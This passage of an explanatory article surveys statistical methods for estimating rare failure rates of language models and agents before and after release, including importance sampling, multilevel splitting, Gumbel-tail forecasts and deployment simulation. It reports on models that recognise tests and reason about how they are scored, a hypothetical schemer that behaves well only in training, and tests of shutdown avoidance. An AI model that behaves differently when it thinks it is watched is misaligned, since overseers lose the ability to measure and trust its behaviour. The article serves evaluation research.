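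On one template, the three models had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. An ordinary test of a few hundred problems would probably show all three as perfect, though one fails more than twice as often as another. These rates are in the three-nines range. The results in the five-nines range came from combinations with no failures in a million trials, for which the upper bound was 0.00053% at 99% confidence. The cross-entropy method can't help with those combinations, because it starts with ordinary samples and can't improve its sampling until one of them fails.

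### An upper bound for weighted tests

A regulator usually wants an upper bound as well as an estimate. The Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't apply to weighted failures, because their total is no longer a whole-number count. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that does. With probability at least 1 − β,

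p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of trials, Z is the average of the weighted results, V is their variance and W is the largest weight that can occur. The defensive mixture is essential here, because without it W could be unlimited.

The tests of the bound used simulated vehicles rather than language models. In one test, a car had to brake behind another, starting from speeds and distances that a simplified model had classed as safe. Collisions were concentrated in a narrow region at the edge of this supposedly safe range. In the other test, a drone had to stay within a range of heights, and it failed in about 1.37% of flights. After a million simulated flights, the bound at 99.9999% confidence was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for ordinary sampling.

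That is a modest gain, and the last term of the formula limits how low the bound can go for rarer failures. At 95% confidence, that term alone is more than 8.6/N, however well the tester chooses the risky cases. An ordinary test with no failures gives a bound of only 3/N. With 3,000 trials, the weighted bound can't go below about 1 in 350, whereas the assistant's 3,000 clean conversations gave a bound of 1 in 1,000. So the weighted bound is useful for measuring failures that ordinary testing would already reveal many times, but not for certifying much lower rates.

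One of the four researchers works for the certification company DNV. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains that the guarantee also depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real system and whether the assumed operating conditions are correct. A simulated drone that handles wind better than the real one would pass with a precise but wrong bound on its failure rate.

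### Multilevel splitting

Another way to reach rare failures is to approach them in stages. Multilevel splitting requires a score s that rises as a case gets closer to failure, such as how near two cars come to colliding. The tester sets a series of levels, L₁ to L_K, with failure at the last one. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

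A failure rate of 1 in a million can be the product of six probabilities of 1 in 10, each of which is easy to measure. The tester draws random cases, scores each by how close it comes to failure, discards the lowest-scoring 90% and copies the rest to restore the original number. The lowest score kept becomes the first level. The tester then changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes its score below that level, and repeats the process to reach the next one. With 5,400 cases at each of the six levels, or 32,400 in total, the estimate would have an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million cases for the same error.

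This calculation assumes that the copies become as varied as fresh random cases. If the changes to them are too small, thousands of cases may descend from the same few ancestors and all lead to the same kind of failure. The method also depends on the score rising as cases get closer to failure. If a model behaves perfectly until a particular phrase appears in the input, and near-matches have no effect, every case without the phrase gets the same low score and the method cannot tell which ones to copy.

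### Low probability estimation

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, called the general problem for language models low probability estimation (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to find by random sampling.

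One motivation for this research was the possibility of a model that behaves well only in training, like Carlsmith's schemer. A developer could define a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might meet in use at least a tiny probability. A good estimator might then detect a non-zero chance of catastrophic behaviour, even if no one had found an input that triggers it. The developer would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident.

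Their experiments were much simpler. They used three small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of words or word fragments drawn independently from eight distributions, such as common English words or pieces of computer code. The model always output the most likely next fragment, so only the inputs were random. The rare event was the model outputting one particular fragment.

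To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs, or about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They selected fragments with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. With that many calls, ordinary sampling would produce even the most common of these fragments less than once on average.

They tried two kinds of importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input fragment separately, according to how much it seemed to favour the target. The other moved through the space of inputs one change at a time, so it could find combinations of fragments that mattered together. The separate adjustments worked better on the smaller models, and the step-by-step search worked better on the larger ones. Both outperformed the methods based on activations, which outperformed ordinary sampling.

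Even so, Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations, because importance sampling over inputs only works if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and there is good reason to believe this is about right.

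### Activation extrapolation and the presumption of independence

The main activation-based method runs the model on n random inputs and records its last set of activations before it chooses a word. It splits each set into a part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and a remainder b. The split makes a and b uncorrelated, meaning they have no linear relationship. The method then treats them as fully independent, which lets it combine the a from any input with the b from any other. From 65,536 real sets of activations it gets about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the model choose the target.

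Suppose the target appears only when a and b are both unusually high, and each is high for 1 input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about six or seven will have a high a and a similar number will have a high b, but probably none will have both. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, of which roughly 43 have both high. The resulting estimate is 1 in 100 million, which is correct if a and b are independent.

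But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose a is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and b is the square of a. Their correlation is zero, although a determines b. Assuming independence gives a probability of 1/9 that a is 1 and b is 0, which never happens. It also gives a probability of 1/9 that both are 0, when the true probability is 1/3. So the assumption can make an estimate too high or too low.

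Wu and Hilton took the idea from a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, "Formalizing the presumption of independence". The presumption is that, when estimating a value nobody can calculate exactly, one should by default treat quantities as independent unless there is a known connection between them.

Assuming independence resembles applying the principle of indifference. People set probabilities equal because they know of no reason for a difference, and they similarly multiply probabilities because they know of no connection between the events. Bernoulli's calculation about the planets relied on assuming independence, as does multiplying the error rates of two safeguards to find how often both will fail.

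Activation extrapolation is easier to defend than assuming, out of ignorance, that all failure rates are equally likely, because it assumes much less. It estimates how each part behaves from measurements on thousands of inputs, and removes any correlation between the parts before treating them as independent. Researchers can also check its results against brute-force sampling, as Wu and Hilton did, whereas they have no such test for the assumption of equally likely rates.

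The estimate still depends on a choice of description, as it did with the cubes. A different direction gives a different split into a and b, and unless the activations follow a bell curve, the parts generally can't be independent for both splits. Wu and Hilton tried several directions before settling on one, which they justified by its likely effect on the accuracy of the estimate. Nothing in the model guarantees that the parts are independent in that direction.

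### Which estimators err in which direction

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They added a form of multilevel splitting that works on activations instead of text. Activations are continuous, so the tester can change them by as little as they like, whereas replacing one word of text can alter its whole meaning. The score was how much more strongly the model favoured the target than the best alternative.

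The three kinds of method made different errors:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Often gives exactly zero for the rarest events, because the search finds no input that causes them |
| Activation extrapolation | Too high, especially for the rarest events |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | Closest to the truth on average, but with a wide scatter and some estimates far too low |

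Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling first partly because of how they scored it. Their measure of error was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. Under this measure an estimate of zero has an infinite error, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that no one could do this in practice, because someone who knew the true probabilities would not need an estimate.

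They proposed a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When it penalized both about equally, multilevel splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better. Wu and Hilton's measure also penalizes underestimates more, giving an error of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high.

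Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. That seems reasonable for deciding what to investigate first. But a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, and activation extrapolation might underestimate on another model.

Multilevel splitting also depends on an assumed model of which activations are normal. Parulekar and Liu used one in which each coordinate varies independently and extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. They traced some of the worst underestimates to this choice. The method can also count activations that no real text would produce.

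Even the true probabilities were uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of nearly 50%. The estimates were often wrong by much larger factors, so this uncertainty doesn't explain the main results. But checking estimates this way quickly becomes impractical as events get rarer. Measuring a rate of 1 in a trillion equally well would require running the model on about 4.3 trillion inputs.

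### Estimates without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center in May 2026, describes a method that runs no inputs through the network. The method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs, which follow a bell curve, and calculates layer by layer how the network transforms it. The simplest version tracks only averages and an overall measure of spread. With a larger compute budget, the method can correct this simple description by adding the relationships between pairs of activations, then among groups of three or four, which capture departures from a bell curve.

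On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that of ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. Ordinary sampling gets steadily worse as the event becomes rarer, and the method's advantage over it grew.

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the network's parameters, a developer could also, in principle, train the network to lower its estimated probability of a catastrophic output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling over inputs, this amounts to finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. A method that doesn't need such inputs might reduce failures that no search has found. But so far this kind of method applies to small networks with random parameters, and nobody has shown that it works on a trained language model.

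### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much they require the tester to know.

| Method | Access to the model | Test for failure | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with a steered model | Weights | A judge for every sampled answer | One fixed request at a time |
| Importance sampling over inputs | Answers are enough, unless the search uses the model's internals | A judge or a list of correct answers | The probability of each input under the original distribution |
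| Activation extrapolation | Weights | An exact rule that can be applied to activations | Random samples from a defined distribution |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | Weights | A score for closeness to failure | Random samples from a defined distribution |
| Calculation without samples | Weights | A formula | A formula |

Companies often keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) secret, so an outside evaluator may be able to use only the second method in the table. The activation-based experiments also concerned a single word fragment chosen by a small model. Wu and Hilton point out that this is unrealistic, since anyone worried about a particular fragment could block it. The failures that matter more, such as an agent carrying out a harmful plan, take many steps. For a conversation, importance sampling also requires a simulated user who responds to each answer, and the importance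 weight includes a factor for every turn.

Errors by the judge can distort the result of a weighted test more than that of an ordinary one. In the case with 400 samples, the altered version gives a harmless answer 80% of the time and the original almost always does, so harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.25. A real failure has a weight of 0.0005. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer, that error counts as much as 2,500 real failures and raises the estimate to about 32 times the true rate.

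The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the input distribution, because no formula describes what users will ask. Sampling outputs efficiently doesn't solve this. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a request that gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, for a failure rate of 1 in a million. If the developer picks 3,000 conversations at random, there is a 74% chance that none contains such a request. In that case, even perfect estimates of the failure probability in all 3,000 would miss the problem.

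If the developer can pick out these requests in its logs, it can test them separately. About 10,000 answers to them would contain 100 failures, enough to estimate the 1% to within about 10%. Multiplying by their share of conversations gives the failure rate of 1 in a million. Measuring that rate as precisely from ordinary conversations would take 100 million of them. This is a very simple form of importance sampling over inputs, with the same weakness. If the developer overlooks another kind of request that causes just as many failures, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the developer won't be able to tell from the test results.

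## Projecting from a small test to millions of uses

A failure rate is an average over everything users ask, and very different mixtures of safe and risky queries can have the same average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public set of safety-test prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 7.50% of answers were unsafe with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure the average, but too few to find many of the prompts that could cause a failure.

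The riskiest queries in a large deployment will also be riskier than those in a small test, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village, even if the average height is the same.

### Three measures of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how risky the worst queries in a much larger deployment would be. They worked with the per-query failure probability, q, which they call the elicitation probability, and defined three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

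- Worst-query risk is the highest q among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries for which q is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Suppose one assistant has a failure probability of 1 in a million on every query. Another has a failure probability of 10% on 1 query in 100,000 and never fails on the rest. The table compares them over one million queries, assuming exactly ten are risky for the second assistant.

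| | Same risk on every query | Risk concentrated in a few queries |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 10% |
| Behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 5% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 65% |

Both assistants have the same expected number of failures, but the second is more dangerous if someone can find a risky query, because that person can repeat it or post it online. Its failures are also easier to prevent, since the developer could block the few queries that cause them. However, a test of 3,000 queries has only about a 3% chance of including any of those queries.

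### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate how high a river will rise in the worst flood of a century from only a few decades of records. Averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve, and the theory's central theorem gives a roughly similar result for maximums. For a wide range of starting distributions, theHIGHEST values from many large samples, suitably rescaled, tend towards a distribution with one of three shapes. One shape applies when values have a firm upper limit and another when huge values are fairly common. The third, the Gumbel distribution, covers many cases in between.

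The Gumbel case makes extrapolation easy. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues use this in five steps:

1. Measure q for each query in the test.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least that high. The top score in a test of 1,000 has a share of about 1 in 1,000.
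4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of the share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares this projection to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down.

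Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails 1 time in 10,000, and the worst of 1,000 queries fails 1 time in 1,000. For simplicity, the projections in the table come from extending a line through these two points rather than through ten points.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
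| 10,000 | −1.64 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | −1.07 | 1 in 18, or about 5% |

The same line gives the other two measures. About 1 query in 6.6 million would have a failure probability above 10%. The riskiest 1% of a million queries would together produce about five failures, nearly half of them from queries that each fail less than once in 1,000 attempts. The aggregate risk is therefore above 99%, although even the worst query gets a harmless answer 95% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high without any single high-risk query.

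The forecast depends heavily on the scale, as the probabilities for the cube factory did. A straight line on an ordinary logarithmic scale would make the failure probability in this example rise tenfold at each step, and the worst query in a million would fail every time. The double logarithm at least prevents the line from going above 100%. Jones and colleagues also draw an analogy with training, where a model's errors tend to decrease along a predictable curve as developers use more computing power. Searching through more queries for the worst one is a similar kind of optimisation, so its results might follow a similar curve. The analogy is a reason to try the double logarithmic scale, but it doesn't prove that the line stays straight.

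Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. If the worst query in 1,000 failed 1 time in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for a million would be 1.4%. If it failed 1 time in 500, the forecast would be 15%. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, because all ten come from the same random test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Jones and colleagues then measured the risk of every query for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. They also tried a simpler method, fitting a normal distribution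 to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln q.

| Worst-query forecasts | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The same error as a factor | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal fit did worse because it mostly reflects ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones. The Gumbel-tail method improved much more with larger tests: its average error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to about 22 with 1,000. When it forecast the risk at 90,000 samples from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

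Across all settings, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten. Since the average error was a factor of about 50, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points, but they would still matter to a developer expecting billions of queries.

The tests also used proxies for harmful answers. Seeing ten failures on each of 1,000 queries with a q of 1 in 10,000 would take 100 million sampled answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the probability of one sentence understates the risk.

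In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. When the worst query failed less than half the time in testing but more than half the time in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, these deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and 100 to 500 answers per query are too few to detect failure probabilities far below 1 in 500.

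Another test used 100,000 system prompts (the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Estimates of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well when system prompts were scored on groups of ten questions.

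All these models date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so the accuracy figures may not apply to a new model. No deployment in the tests came close to a million queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger scales but did not check this, because doing so would have required generating millions of queries. They also assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as the deployed ones.

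Later work has made the proxies less necessary. Angell and colleagues replaced them with estimates of q from importance sampling, and used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The prediction was good, but it extrapolated only to a set about twice as large. Parulekar and Liu suggest that estimates from multilevel splitting could also be used as inputs.

### When the line misleads

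Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify three sources of error in these forecasts. The first is chance variation in the ten highest scores. When shares are assigned to those scores in the usual way, this variation makes the line too steep on average and the forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature, since the true relationship can bend either way beyond the range of the test. The third is a rare type of query that appears in the deployment but not in the test.

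The third is the most serious. If only 1 conversation in 20,000 contains a type of request that the assistant handles very badly, a test of 3,000 conversations will probably miss it, and the ten highest scores will all come from other types of request. If those scores carry little information about the missing type, no method of extrapolation can predict its risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts that moderation software had flagged as toxic. They measured how likely each of eleven open models from Google and Alibaba, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, was to begin its reply with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer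 than Jones and colleagues ever used, and the first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm.

A larger test doesn't reliably remove the bias. For a related score, the probability of harmful words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. In each case the deployment was ten times as large as the test. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding a fixed safety margin based on one test size.

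Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its riskiest scores follow a straight line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password from a small model, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so it would help most when a developer has to make many forecasts from small tests. It could also make the score less trustworthy, because a model can learn to start its reply safely and cause harm later.

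A developer can also keep forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest q among real queries and using the line to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The developer could then refit the line as new types of query arrive.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The Gumbel-tail method concerns one defined behaviour. A developer may also want to know how likely the next failure is to be of a kind that no test has revealed. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to estimate such probabilities while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

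number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose an early release of the assistant produces 200 failures in 200,000 conversations, and ten kinds of failure appear exactly once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then about 10/200, or 5%. Since 1 conversation in 1,000 fails, about 1 in 20,000 will fail in a new way, or about 50 a day at one million conversations a day.

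To see why this works, suppose we set aside one of the 200 failures at random. There is a 5% chance that its kind is missing from the other 199, because ten of the 200 were of a kind that appeared only once. If the failures are exchangeable, the one we set aside could just as well have been the last to arrive, so 5% is also a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

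Software testers use the estimate in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats this like an ecologist's survey of species in a forest and estimates the probability that the next input will belong to an undiscovered species. When that probability becomes very low, further testing of the same kind will find little. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that a security assessor report the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a weakness the assessor missed, and that certifiers set a maximum for it. The estimate applies only to attackers with no more resources and no better tools than the assessor.

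The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort the failures, which is the partition problem again. If a reviewer sorts the 200 failures only into dangerous instructions and leaks of private data, neither kind appears just once and the estimate is zero. If the reviewer treats every transcript as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to machine learning systems in use, requires developers to define the conditions they count in a way that reflects differences in reliability. It also extends the estimate beyond conditions that testers have never seen to include those they have seen too few times.

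After 3,000 conversations without a failure, no kind of failure has appeared once, so the estimate is zero. This is no more believable than a failure rate of zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N observations is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

of the truth. For 3,000 conversations at 95% confidence, this is about 9 percentage points, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%. Even for the 200,000 conversations in the example, the margin is about 1.1 percentage points, more than 200 times the estimate of 1 in 20,000.

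The bound from Li and colleagues, described earlier, applies to the same question. In their experiments, it held even when one session could contain several kinds of failure and when software judged whether a failure was new by comparing its description with earlier ones.

### Choosing which prompts to test again

Both kinds of forecast need a record of failures or near-failures, which takes a lot of sampling to build if every prompt gets the same number of answers. Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to concentrate the sampling. Qwen answered each of 5,694 prompts five times and had no failures on 4,923 of them. In a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, it failed at least once on 790 of those 4,923 prompts (16%).

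To predict which ones, they trained a standard classification program on the first five answers to other prompts, using the wording and meaning of each prompt. They then ranked the 4,923 prompts by predicted risk, and 41% of the top tenth failed in the longer test. Retesting only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random selection. For Gemma, the figure was 18.7%.

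A much simpler rule did nearly as well for Qwen. It ranked each prompt by its similarity to the five known failures most like it. This found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection, compared with 2.54 times for the trained program. A developer could therefore start by retesting the prompts that most resemble known failures.

Collecting 150 answers to each of the 5,694 prompts takes about 854,000 answers, whereas collecting five answers to each and testing only the top-ranked tenth for longer takes about 102,000. But three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside that tenth, so a low rank doesn't show that a prompt is safe. If a developer used the ranking to find the ten highest scores for a Gumbel-tail forecast, leaving out any very risky prompts would tend to make the forecast too low.

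Repeated testing also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, independently each time, would make 14% of safe prompts look risky after 150 answers. The automated judge in this study agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. Only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently safe prompts failed in the longer test, so independent false alarms must have been rarer than about 1 in 4,000 harmless answers for that model. But a judge may also misclassify every answer to the same prompt in the same way. A person should read the flagged answer before the developer counts the prompt as a hidden failure.

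## When tests do not resemble use

Both a zero-failure bound and a forecast of the riskiest queries assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. If they don't, a system can pass every test and still fail often in use. Suppose an assistant never fails in English and always fails in Portuguese. If all 3,000 test conversations are in English, it will pass every one. Its failure rate in use will equal the share of conversations that are in Portuguese, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even three billion English test conversations would not narrow that range.

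To get a bound, the assessor needs something that links the test to use. Let T(x) be the share of test conversations with input x, U(x) the share of conversations in use with that input, and q(x) the per-query failure probability. If no input is more than S times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use = Σ U(x) q(x) ≤ S × Σ T(x) q(x) = S × failure rate in the test

If S is 5, 3,000 clean conversations give a bound of 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. In the first example, Portuguese never appears in the test, so S is infinite and the inequality gives no bound. The inequality also requires q(x) to be the same in the test and in use, which is false if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

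### Different users

Nobody can state the share of every possible input, so testers group inputs into classes. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out the bound in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) for systems such as nuclear reactor protection software, where each class is a kind of emergency. S is then the largest ratio of a class's share in use to its share in the test.

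In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes and give the usual 95% bound of 0.1%. One class has only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of real emergencies, the bound rises to 4%, because six passes are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 40% within the class. Similarly, if an assistant has only 30 test conversations on a new kind of task, and those tasks grow from 1% to 10% of use, the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

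The remedy is to run more tests wherever the mix is uncertain. If the share of any one class could be up to 10 percentage points higher than expected, adding 300 tests to each of the five classes keeps the bound at 0.1% but makes the whole test 50% larger. Adding 300 tests only to the rare class takes a fifth as many extra tests, but the bound could then rise to about 0.23%.

Reweighting the classes can correct for a changed mix of users, but only if the classes are well chosen and failures within each class are as likely in use as in the test. A tester who asks for medical advice may describe the symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would, and giving medical conversations more weight doesn't correct for that.

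### Opponents who search for failures

Some users look for inputs that make the system fail, and change their approach according to what works. These inputs don't make up a fixed share of use, so a tester can't weight results by that share. Suppose ordinary use produces a million conversations a day, one of which ends in failure. Then someone posts a prompt online that causes a failure half the time, and 2,000 people try it the next day. That day has about 1,000 failures, although neither the model nor its ordinary users have changed.

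No formula corrects for this, even if a tester has measured how often skilled attackers succeed, because nobody knows in advance how many people will attack the system or what they will have learned by then.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell the two apart. Separate copies of the model read full transcripts and classified each one as a test or a real conversation. They classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests. They relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

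A model may recognise a test without acting on it, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it answered. They looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model. It appeared in 62% of transcripts from tests for scheming and 76% of those from tests for cheating on tasks, but in 0.12% of real conversations. Another model rated, from 0 to 100, how much this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was 51 in the scheming tests, 73 in the cheating tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's written reasoning, but they suggest that recognising a test often affects behaviour.

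*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. The experiments found at least three weakly related traits, and only one of 15 correlations between experiments was statistically significant. A low score on one measure of test recognition is therefore weak evidence of a low score on another.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of test conversations as tests and never fails in those. A test of 3,000 conversations then gives only as much information about its failure rate in use as 30 would, and the bound on that rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound. Using many kinds of test doesn't help if the model follows the same strategy in all of them. There is no statistical correction for this, because the tests contain no information about how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing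 it. The alternative is to build tests that the model can't distinguish from real use.

### Longer agent tasks

Agents often work on much longer tasks in use than in tests. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test runs of ten steps each without a failure. If every step has the same independent chance of failure, those 30,000 steps give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on that chance. For a task of 500 steps, the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 5%.

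This correction is valid only if step 400 is no riskier than step 4. An agent that loses track of its instructions after 100 steps would pass every ten-step test and could fail every long task. The tester therefore needs some long runs, which are hard to make realistic. A coding agent may use software tools hundreds of times, and the results depend on files and websites that keep changing. Giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

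Williams and colleagues instead had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the first model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. This is a promising partial correction, but a simulation that looks realistic can still miss the rare conditions in which an agent causes harm.

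### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Draw recent conversations with the current model at random, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
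3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a judge model count the known kinds.
4. Use the share of responses with each kind as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from hate speech to lying about using tools, some of which would not meet a strict definition of harm. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

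Real conversations have few of the cues that identify a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Replaying recent conversations also gives a realistic mix of users, as long as people use the new version much as they used the old one.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The paper doesn't state this median, but its rates for GPT-5.4 give the same figure. The table, calculated from those rates, includes two simpler methods. One assumes the previous version's rates will continue. The other uses "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave, and converts the results into rates using the record of earlier versions.

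| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Categories | Median error (factor) | Largest error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation | 20 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Previous version's rates | 20 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Challenging prompts | 9 | 1.9 | Over 30 |

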